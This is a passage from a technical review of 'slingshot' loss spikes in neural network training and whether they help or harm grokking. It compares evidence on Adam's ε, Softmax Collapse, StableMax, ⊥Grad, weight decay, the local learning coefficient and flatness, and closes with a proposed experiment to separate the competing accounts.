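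This way of counting is biased in favour of slingshots. Suppose the first slingshot begins a fifth of the way through training, and test accuracy fluctuates around a constant level for the entire run. The highest test accuracy will come after the first slingshot begins in about 80% of runs, or 12 of 15, even though the slingshots had no effect. A slow improvement unrelated to slingshots would make the imbalance larger. Longer training also gives a network more time to have slingshots and to improve, so the two will tend to occur together.

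In one run on all 50,000 images, test accuracy peaked in the epochs after a slingshot, with the highest peak very late in training. This timing is more informative than a before-and-after count. But a spike makes the network misclassify examples it had been getting right, so some of the later rise is just recovery. A useful test would compare accuracy before the spike with accuracy after the recovery, and ideally also with that of a copy of the network trained for the same time without a spike.

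### The best ε on a synthetic task

On the synthetic task with eight classes, the best validation accuracy came late in training at ε = 10⁻⁵, which complicates the idea that a smaller ε is better. The network with this ε had slingshots, although the same setting prevented both slingshots and grokking on division.

This partly supports the link between slingshots and generalisation, because good performance accompanied slingshots rather than a particular ε. But the network with the default ε of 10⁻⁸ also had slingshots and generalised less well, so having slingshots did not by itself determine how well a network generalised. Either the number or size of the slingshots matters, or ε affects generalisation in some other way.

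Thilak and colleagues also varied the decay rates β₁ and β₂, and again the settings with higher validation accuracy produced slingshots. In several of these runs, the best accuracy came only after 60,000 epochs. Networks with β₂ = 0 and β₁ above 0.2 diverged and are scored at chance level in the comparison, so they provide no evidence about whether slingshots improve generalisation. With 256 validation examples, the standard error is about three percentage points when accuracy is near 50%. Small differences between settings could therefore be due to chance, particularly since each setting is represented by its best epoch.

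### Accuracy that rises in steps

In Liu and colleagues' training run on division, test accuracy rose in steps, one for each loss spike. This run avoids the problem of comparing different optimisers, because ε stayed the same throughout. A gradual process unrelated to the spikes would be unlikely to raise accuracy at every spike and change it little in between.

So something about the spike, or the period around it, probably matters for generalisation in this run. One possibility, suggested by Liu and colleagues, is that the spike itself helps by pushing the network out of its current low-loss state, so that training resumes in a different region, which may be flatter and generalise better.

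Prieto and colleagues had earlier proposed that slingshots could help by preventing complete Softmax Collapse. A spike restores the gradients that the correct classes had lost. The spike would only repair the damage done by the rounding error, and the ordinary learning that follows would improve generalisation.

Both ideas predict a staircase, so observing one doesn't show which is right. Their predictions differ when the loss is computed accurately. Removing the spikes should delay generalisation if the jump itself helps, but if the benefit comes from restoring the gradients, a network that never loses them should generalise without the spikes.

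Bai and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a transformer, in spikes they call benign. Before each of these spikes, training loss is very low but test loss is still high. Afterwards, test loss falls rapidly. But they assign the label after seeing the outcome, and other spikes in their experiments did not help. The benign spikes therefore show that improvement can follow a spike, but not how often it does.

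### Slingshots compared with random jumps

The experiments on 40-bit parity tested the effect of the jump more directly. The comparison used 100 training runs of a network with 128 hidden units, trained with cross-entropy and AdamW, and a program picked out the slingshots by the loss limits of 0.01 and 0.1. The measure of improvement was

log (test loss after / test loss before)

which is negative if the test loss fell. There were two controls. One used intervals of the same length in which no slingshot occurred. The other started from the weights just before a slingshot and moved them the same distance as the slingshot did, but in a random direction. The percentages in the table assume natural logarithms.

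| Interval | Median log ratio | Change in test loss |
|---|---|---|
| With a slingshot | −0.438 | −35% |
| Same length, no slingshot | −0.039 | −4% |
| With a random jump of the same size | −0.369 | −31% |

The difference between slingshots and ordinary intervals was statistically significant (p < 0.05), but the difference between slingshots and random jumps was not. The test was Mood's median test, which checks whether one group has unusually many values above the two groups' combined median. It ignores how far each value lies from the median, so it can easily miss a modest difference. The slingshot's direction may therefore matter somewhat, but the evidence is too weak to show that it does.

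More surprisingly, random jumps produced 83% of the slingshots' median gain over ordinary intervals. This network has about 5,400 weights, and in a space with that many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular one. The typical cosine similarity between a random jump and the slingshot it replaced would therefore be only about 0.014. If slingshots worked mainly by following a special route to a better solution, we would expect random jumps to do much worse.

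A random jump might help because almost any disturbance moves the network out of a poor region. It may also set off a slingshot. Just before a slingshot, AdamW's v is small, so a random jump that causes errors on the training data could trigger large steps. The control would then include a large optimiser step in a useful direction as well as the random jump, which would make the similar results less surprising. Repeating the random jumps with v restored to an ordinary level would help separate the two effects.

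The comparison also depends on where each interval starts. Slingshots happen after the network has fitted its training data, when its test loss may still be high. Ordinary intervals can come from other stages with less room for improvement. Random jumps start where slingshots start, so they are a better-matched control, but they still contain a jump. The ideal control would start from the same weights and train for the same time without any large movement in the weights.

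In one run, repeated AdamW resets made the slingshots much smaller, and the final test loss was considerably higher than in a normal run. Because the two runs had the same initial weights and task, this is good evidence that suppressing slingshots can hurt generalisation. But it is only one pair of runs, and the resets also change how AdamW behaves afterwards.

Test loss can fall without the network getting more answers right. If a network gets a test example wrong with a margin of −5, its loss on that example is 5.0, and halving all the logits reduces this to 2.6 without correcting the answer. Shrinking logits are unlikely to explain the gains from slingshots on parity, because the weight norm rose during them, which would normally make the logits larger and increase the loss on wrong answers. Comparing test accuracy as well would show whether the network got more answers right.

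### Do larger spikes lead to earlier grokking?

If spikes caused generalisation, making them smaller should usually delay it. Itin (2026), in *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability*, looked for this effect in a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 113 from 30% of the addition table. The 15 runs used a weight decay of 1 and five variants of the optimiser, with three random seeds per variant. All of them grokked, taking between 11,400 and 21,900 steps.

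Clipping the gradients reduced the median size of the largest spike from 0.57 to 0.14, and a rule that shortens unusually long steps reduced it to 0.13. The median time to grok was 14,600 steps for ordinary AdamW, 18,400 with clipping and 15,600 with the step-shortening rule. These differences are no larger than those between AdamW runs with different seeds. Across all 15 runs, the rank correlation between spike size and time to grok was 0.22, which is compatible with no relationship (p = 0.43).

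That calculation included spikes that came after grokking, which can't have caused it. When only the earlier spikes were counted, the correlation was 0.50 (p = 0.06), so larger spikes tended to go with later grokking. Itin points out that this is partly because a run that takes longer to grok has more time to produce a large spike. Training time can therefore make spikes look harmful here, and can also make them look helpful when the best checkpoint comes late.

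These results do not rule out a benefit from full slingshots. The largest spike in any of the 15 runs reached a loss of only 0.71, while random guessing among the 113 possible answers gives 4.7. Strong weight decay also gives a network another way to generalise. Itin trained 15 more networks without weight decay, and the loss spiked much higher in some of them, reaching 546 in one. None grokked, and their final test accuracy was about 25%. A large spike is therefore not enough to make a network grok, at least within 50,000 steps, but in the original division experiment test accuracy only began to improve after twice that many.

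### A measure of how simple the solution is

The parity experiments also examined whether a slingshot moves the network to a simpler solution, using a quantity called the local learning coefficient (LLC). It describes how much room there is around a minimum for the weights to vary without raising the loss noticeably. Let V(δ) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within δ of the minimum. As δ shrinks towards zero,

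V(δ) is proportional to δ^LLC

apart from a logarithmic factor. A small LLC means that the volume shrinks slowly, because many nearby settings work almost equally well. A few simple losses show how it differs from curvature.

| Loss | LLC | Fall in volume when δ is 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| ½hx², for any positive curvature h | 1/2 | 10-fold |
| x⁴ | 1/4 | 3.2-fold |
| ½(x² + y²) | 1 | 100-fold |
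| ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², near a point on the valley floor | 1/2 | 10-fold |

An ordinary bowl-shaped minimum has an LLC of half the number of weights, however steep the bowl is. The loss in the valley depends on two weights, but the LLC is only 1/2 because moving along the valley floor doesn't change the loss. The steep and gentle parts of the valley have the same LLC, as they should if the network makes the same predictions everywhere along the floor. The LLC therefore avoids the rescaling problem that affects measures of flatness.

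Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, explain why a low LLC might go with good generalisation. In Bayesian learning, which gives each region of weight space a probability based on the data, a region's probability is roughly e^(−F), with

F = nL + LLC × log n

where n is the number of training examples and L is the lowest average training loss in the region. If two regions fit 1,000 examples equally well but have LLCs of 60 and 40, the simpler region is 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, times as probable. The LLC also governs the expected error on new data in this setting.

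They derived the LLC for a network with one hidden layer of K units that square their inputs. On arithmetic modulo p, its typical value is

K(3p − 1)/2

for networks that are not too wide. This is slightly less than half the number of weights, because each unit can be rescaled without changing the output. If a solution effectively uses fewer distinct units, the smaller number replaces K, under some technical conditions. With p = 97, a solution that uses 100 distinct units has an LLC of 14,500, and one that uses 20 has an LLC of 2,900. On this view, grokking is a move from a memorising solution with a high LLC to a generalising one with a low LLC. In Cullen and colleagues' experiments, estimates of the LLC made from training data alone tracked the start of generalisation.

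In the parity networks trained with cross-entropy, the LLC and the test loss were also both high before a slingshot and lower immediately afterwards. The run with AdamW resets ended with a higher LLC than the matching run with slingshots. Since the LLC doesn't use the test data, this is separate evidence that the network changed to a simpler solution and did not just happen to do better on the test examples.

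The Bayesian argument calls for caution here because it concerns which region is more probable as the amount of data grows, while a slingshot happens as an optimiser trains on a fixed dataset. Cullen and colleagues therefore treat the question of which region is preferred separately from the question of when training moves there. Their networks also used squared error, whereas cross-entropy on perfectly fitted data has no minimum at finite weights, so the definition applies to it only approximately.

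Very large margins could also lower the estimated LLC without making the solution simpler. With the hinge loss, a network that has memorised its data can have exactly zero loss throughout a region around its weights, which makes its LLC zero. Cross-entropy becomes almost as flat when the margins are large. Slingshots on parity raised the weight norm, so part of the fall in the LLC could come from more confident predictions. Comparing networks at the same training loss, or with similar margins, would reduce this effect.

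Researchers usually estimate the LLC by moving the weights around the trained solution in small, noisy gradient steps and recording how much the loss rises. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) calls the LLC extremely hard to measure and describes tuning the settings of this procedure to keep it stable. A drop in the LLC after a slingshot would be more convincing if it held across many runs and a range of sampling settings.

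## When does a slingshot help, and when does it harm?

A slingshot seems to help a network that has almost stopped learning but harm one that is still improving. Networks can also generalise late without slingshots if weight decay or a different loss keeps useful learning going. In the few direct comparisons, networks did better with a loss that prevents slingshots than with the standard loss that causes them.

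### Weight decay and fixed lengths

Thilak and colleagues showed in their appendix that the division network can generalise without full slingshot cycles. They trained it with several strengths of weight decay between 0 and 1. As weight decay increased, the slingshots disappeared, and test accuracy rose soon after training accuracy instead of after a long delay. Addition and multiplication gave similar results. The loss and the last-layer norm still fluctuated, so these runs don't show that perfectly stable training is enough.

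In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), networks learned modular addition and multiplication together, using AdamW at a learning rate of 10⁻³. The table shows the mean number of steps before the networks grokked addition, over three runs per setting.

| Weight decay | Steps to grok | Weight decay × steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | – |
| 0.1 | 97,967 | 9,800 |
| 0.2 | 45,167 | 9,000 |
| 0.3 | 28,467 | 8,500 |
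| 0.5 | 16,267 | 8,100 |
| 1.0 | 13,333 | 13,300 |

Doubling the weight decay roughly halves the delay for values between 0.1 and 0.5. This suggests that the steady shrinking of the weights, rather than occasional jumps, determines how long the delay lasts. The evidence isn't conclusive, because weight decay can also trigger loss spikes, and stronger weight decay would trigger them sooner.

Too much weight decay prevents learning. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), very small networks of about 12,000 parameters were trained on addition modulo 10. Of these, 20% grokked without weight decay, 90% with a weight decay of 0.1, and none with 1.0. A fully connected network in Prieto and colleagues' experiments tolerated much more weight decay, but also failed to generalise fully at a value of 8.

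Thilak and colleagues also fixed the lengths of the features and the last-layer weights, so that only the temperature determined the range of the logits. At a temperature of 1, every logit lies between −1 and 1. With 97 possible answers, the correct one can then have a probability of at most 7%, and the loss can't fall below 2.6. Lower temperatures allowed a closer fit but made training less stable. A temperature of 0.25 was a good compromise and led to almost perfect test accuracy on multiplication and late generalisation on division.

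Thilak and colleagues concluded from these experiments that preventing uncontrolled growth of the weights may matter most for generalisation. Later results make this doubtful, because some networks grok while their weights grow.

### StableMax and ⊥Grad

Prieto and colleagues designed two changes to training that lead to generalisation without weight decay. The first, StableMax, replaces the exponential in the softmax function with a function that changes much more slowly:

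s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0

s(x) = 1/(1 − x) if x < 0

StableMax gives class k a probability of s(zₖ) divided by the sum of s over all classes. For logits of 9, −9 and −9, s is 10, 0.1 and 0.1, so the first class has a probability of 0.98 and the loss is 0.02. The standard fp32 loss for the same logits is exactly zero. With StableMax, logits in this pattern must reach several thousand before rounding removes the small terms.

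A network with two hidden layers stayed at chance level when trained with the standard loss on 40% of the addition table modulo 113. With StableMax, it grokked while its weight norm rose substantially, so grokking does not require a falling weight norm. StableMax also led to grokking on the other common tasks, in both fully connected networks and transformers.

The second change, ⊥Grad (read "ortho-grad"), targets the scaling of the logits. It removes the part of the gradient g that points along the weight vector θ:

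g⊥ = g − (θ·g / θ·θ) θ

If the weights are (3, 4) and the gradient is (−2, −1), an ordinary step makes the weight vector longer. ⊥Grad subtracts the part of the gradient that lies along the weights, which leaves (−0.8, 0.6). This is at right angles to the weights, so a small step turns the vector and hardly changes its length. Prieto and colleagues prove that a small enough such step still lowers the loss, unless the subtraction leaves a gradient of zero.

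⊥Grad is only approximate with Adam, because Adam divides each part of the gradient by its own recent size, which can bring back some of the growth that ⊥Grad removed. Plain gradient descent doesn't have this problem, and with ⊥Grad it reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. This is a clear example of generalisation without a slingshot, although strictly it isn't grokking, because there was no long period of memorisation first. The Adam version also generalised sooner than AdamW did with its best weight decay setting.

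These methods are less useful on ordinary tasks. Prieto and colleagues tried them on image classifiers and on the language model GPT-2 small, all trained with some weight decay. ImageNet has 1,000 image classes, and WikiText-103 is a collection of Wikipedia articles. For text, the score is how often the correct next token was among the model's five most likely choices.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | WikiText-103 |
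|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 87.2% | 60.0% | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| StableMax | 87.0% | 60.6% | 65.9% | 51.9% |
| ⊥Grad | 87.2% | 62.7% | 69.0% | 59.6% |

StableMax is therefore better as a test of what stops grokking than as a general replacement for softmax.

Prieto and colleagues also found that a large ε in Adam sometimes prevented grokking before Softmax Collapse could, because ε dominated the denominator of the update once the gradients were tiny. The division network with ε = 10⁻⁵ may have failed to grok for the same reason.

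### Layer normalisation, weight decay or neither

Barron and colleagues argue that the effect of a slingshot depends on what controls the size of the weights.

Barron and colleagues first consider networks with layer normalisation before the output layer and no weight decay, such as the original division transformer. Doubling the weights that feed into the normalisation doesn't change the logits, but an Adam update of the same size turns the doubled weight vector only about half as far. The effect of an update on these weights therefore depends on the relative step, η/‖θ‖, where η is the learning rate and ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector. If each spike lengthens the weight vector, later steps become relatively smaller. They call this an accidental learning-rate decay.

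This is an interpretation of earlier results, since their accuracies come from networks in the other two settings. A single brief spike may also have little effect on the relative step. Suppose the weights have a length of 60 and the spike moves them by 8.5 at right angles, about as far as ten fully aligned steps would in the division network. Their new length is √(60² + 8.5²), or 60.6, so the relative step shrinks by only 1%. A large reduction would need a long period of instability, which is possible because the loss in the division run fluctuated throughout the plateau.

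With strong weight decay, the spikes coincided with worse results. On addition modulo 31 with a weight decay of 1, a small transformer reached a test accuracy of 94 ± 5% with the standard loss and 100 ± 0% with the corrected loss. This gap is small compared with the variation between runs, but the corrected loss also led to faster grokking for all five random seeds, which is less likely to be due to chance.

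Slingshots did the most harm in networks with neither layer normalisation nor weight decay. On a² + b² modulo 97, one spike reduced test accuracy from 61% to 23% with the standard loss, while the network with the corrected loss continued to 85%. On a³ + b, a spike reduced accuracy from 60% to 21%.

The timing may explain part of the difference from the division run. The division network was still near chance level when its accuracy began to rise in steps, so a large jump could do little damage. The a² + b² network had already learned much of the rule, so a jump could destroy useful features. This explanation is an inference, because the two experiments also differ in architecture and in Adam's ε. Barron and colleagues used ε = 10⁻¹⁶ for a² + b², which lets Adam take almost full-sized steps even when gradients are extremely small. The default ε might have produced a less destructive spike.

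Networks without weight decay can also lose accuracy after they have grokked. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes a fully connected network whose test accuracy rose late in training and then collapsed. With a weight decay of 0.01, accuracy stayed near its peak. The collapse may be unrelated to slingshots, but an experiment that ends as soon as a network groks can miss later harm of this kind.

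The parity experiments in *the slingshot helps with learning* don't fit neatly into the three settings. They used weight decay, yet slingshots usually lowered test loss, and suppressing them by resetting AdamW left test loss higher. This may be because the weight decay was too weak to help the network generalise quickly without jumps. It shrank the weights by 0.01% per step, compared with 0.1% in Barron and colleagues' transformer. Changing only the weight decay in the parity network would show whether slingshots start to do harm at some level of decay.

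### Does the harm come from the jump or from the lost gradient?

The standard loss causes both Softmax Collapse and the spikes that follow it, so comparing it with the corrected loss doesn't separate their effects. Barron and colleagues' other results on addition modulo 31 help separate them. The table gives test accuracy in percent, from three to five runs per setting, all with a weight decay of 1. The zero-sum projection is Liu and colleagues' method of subtracting the mean logit gradient.

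| Loss | ε = 10⁻⁸ | ε = 10⁻¹² | ε = 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected, fp32 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 99.6 ± 0.7 | 99.0 ± 2.3 |
| Standard, fp32 | 94.3 ± 5.4 | 96.4 ± 5.1 | 96.5 ± 4.3 |
| Standard, bf16 | 93.3 ± 7.4 | 94.9 ± 4.9 | 94.2 ± 8.3 |
| StableMax, fp32 | 97.3 ± 4.7 | 95.6 ± 2.0 | 97.3 ± 4.3 |
| Zero-sum projection, fp32 | 97.9 ± 3.2 | 48.9 ± 2.6 | 49.3 ± 2.5 |

At ε = 10⁻⁸, the standard loss gives nearly the same test accuracy in fp32, where it spikes repeatedly, as in bf16, where it doesn't. The corrected loss reaches 100.0 ± 0.1% in bf16, so low precision is not a problem in itself. Much of the harm in this setting may therefore come from the missing gradient rather than the jumps, though the variation between runs is too large to rule out a small effect from them.

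The zero-sum projection prevents spikes, but accuracy with it falls below 50% at smaller values of ε. Barron and colleagues attribute the drop to the weak gradient that remains for the correct class, but the gradient's small size can't fully explain it. If collapse only made the gradient 31 times smaller, the equilibrium margin would fall by log 31, or 3.4, to about 24 at ε = 10⁻¹² and 33 at ε = 10⁻¹⁶. The actual margin was 18.9 in both cases.

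The projection can also change the direction of the gradient. Suppose a network gives two wrong answers probabilities of 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 0.2 × 10⁻⁸. After collapse, the computed gradient is (0, 2, 0.2) × 10⁻⁸, with the correct class first. Subtracting the mean gives about (−0.73, 1.27, −0.53) × 10⁻⁸. Because the last entry is negative, training raises the logit of the less likely wrong answer when it should lower it. Part of the gradient therefore pushes the wrong answers toward equal probability instead of increasing the margin.

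At ε = 10⁻¹², the network with spikes reached 96%, much better than the network with the zero-sum projection but slightly worse than the one with the corrected loss. Spikes may help when the gradient is inaccurate and be unnecessary when it is accurate. This is only an inference, because the projection affects more than just the spikes.

### Restarting learning after Softmax Collapse

Prieto and colleagues suggest that slingshots help by preventing complete Softmax Collapse. For this to be true, collapse must stop useful learning, and a slingshot must restart it.

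There is good evidence that collapse can stop learning. When Prieto and colleagues trained networks on larger parts of the addition table without weight decay, test accuracy began to rise, then stopped rising when collapse set in. It stopped earlier in fp32 than in fp64, and earlier still in fp16, a 16-bit format. The same happened with SGD when they divided the learning rate by the gradient's length to keep the steps from shrinking, so collapse can stop learning without Adam.

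In another experiment, the researchers took a network that was generalising and multiplied the correct class's logits by zero from epoch 6,000 onwards. This removed the correct class's gradient, and learning stopped. However, the intervention is cruder than real collapse because setting the correct logit to zero also changes the probabilities of all the wrong classes, and so their gradients.

Collapse doesn't reliably lead to a useful slingshot. A spike brings back the correct-class gradients, but in the runs where collapse had halted learning, no slingshot got test accuracy rising again.

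This account explains why a slingshot can look helpful in one experiment and harmful in another. A slingshot may be an improvement over a network that has stopped learning, but it is an interruption compared with a network that keeps accurate gradients throughout. The account explains the parity results less well, because there collapse removes only half of the useful gradient and there is less learning to restart. The parity networks probably benefited in some other way.

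### Renewed feature learning and smaller relative steps

A jump might also help by replacing features that only memorise the training data. Thilak and colleagues saw features change rapidly around each slingshot, but this doesn't show that the change caused the improvement. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more directly in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* by controlling the relative step η/‖θ‖. They call this ratio the effective learning rate, but it differs from Adam's η/(√v + ε).

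A transformer learned addition modulo 117 from 20% of the addition table. When its weight vector was periodically rescaled to its original norm, the network generalised quickly and consistently. Networks whose weight norm could change needed strong weight decay to do the same. This suggests that weight decay helps partly by keeping each update large relative to the weights, and that a small weight norm is not valuable in itself.

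In another experiment, Lyle and colleagues first trained networks at a learning rate too low for grokking, in some cases for several hundred thousand steps. Raising the learning rate to 10⁻² then changed which hidden units were active, and the networks grokked. Raising it to only 10⁻³ had neither effect. The researchers could therefore choose when grokking began, which is the best evidence that a period of larger steps can help a network long after it has fitted its data.

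Updates also grow during a slingshot. Liu and colleagues measured a roughly fortyfold increase in last-layer updates at a spike. But this increase is brief and comes from Adam's own instability, whereas Lyle and colleagues kept the learning rate high for longer and then lowered it smoothly. Their results make it plausible that slingshots help by renewing feature learning, but they don't show that such a short burst is enough.

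Large changes in the features can also lead from one poor solution to another. When Lyle and colleagues added layer normalisation and kept the weights at a fixed length, their network failed to generalise at all. They explain that layer normalisation made the inputs to the attention layer too large, so attention focused too narrowly and became hard to train. Applying weight decay to the normalisation's scale factors solved the problem. Random jumps may have worked nearly as well as slingshots on parity because that network could find better features from many starting points, but other networks may not be able to do so from as many.

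Lyle and colleagues' image experiments also suggest that the earlier layers matter more than the last one. They trained networks on part of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs, then on all of it for another 70. In the second stage, a network whose weights could grow freely changed its features less than one with fixed-length weights, even though their updates were about the same size. Changing the last layer's learning rate made no noticeable difference as long as the earlier layers kept theirs. The growth of the last-layer norm may therefore be a sign of a slingshot but not the part that helps.

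Whether accidental learning-rate decay helps may also depend on when it happens. Lyle and colleagues find that a network needs large relative steps to change its features, and smaller ones afterwards to keep a good solution stable. A slingshot that makes the weights much longer also makes the relative steps smaller. If this happens after the network has found useful features, it may help to preserve them. If it happens earlier, it could delay generalisation. Learning-rate decay is therefore a better explanation for why accuracy lasts than for why it first rises.

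Repeated jumps may not be necessary even when larger steps help. Lyle and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using schedules that repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate. Final scores were often similar regardless of the number of cycles, and a single cycle of decay performed about as well. Lyle and colleagues attribute most of the benefit in these runs to spending enough time at useful learning rates rather than to raising the learning rate again late in training.

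### Escape to a flatter region

Liu and colleagues suggest that slingshots help by leading to flatter regions, which requires flatness itself to help networks generalise. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova and Petzka, 2025) provides some evidence that it does. The study used grokking to separate the effect of flatness from that of neural collapse, the regular arrangement that features often approach late in training. Networks generalised equally well whether training encouraged neural collapse or prevented it. But when training pushed networks away from flat solutions, they generalised later, even on datasets where such a delay is unusual.

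The experiments used relative flatness, which accounts for the size of the weights and so avoids part of the rescaling problem. They therefore support the claim that flatness helps, but not the claim that slingshots make a network flatter. Unlike a catapult, a slingshot can end in a sharper region.

The most relevant evidence from slingshots themselves is the drop in the local learning coefficient in the parity experiments, which suggests a move to a simpler solution. Better features could produce the same drop, so it doesn't show that flatness is the cause. Measuring relative flatness and feature change just before a slingshot and after the network recovers would help separate the two explanations, especially if the networks compared had similar margins.

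### An experiment to separate the accounts

A good way to compare these explanations would be to train the original division network with the corrected loss, using the same starting weights and ε as the standard run. If it generalised sooner without spikes, that would support the Softmax Collapse account.

If the corrected run generalised later, researchers could briefly raise the learning rate at the times when the standard run had slingshots. Faster generalisation would support renewed feature learning or an escape to a flatter region as the explanation. In a separate run, they could lower the learning rate to match the smaller relative steps after each slingshot, without adding a jump. An improvement would support accidental learning-rate decay as the explanation.
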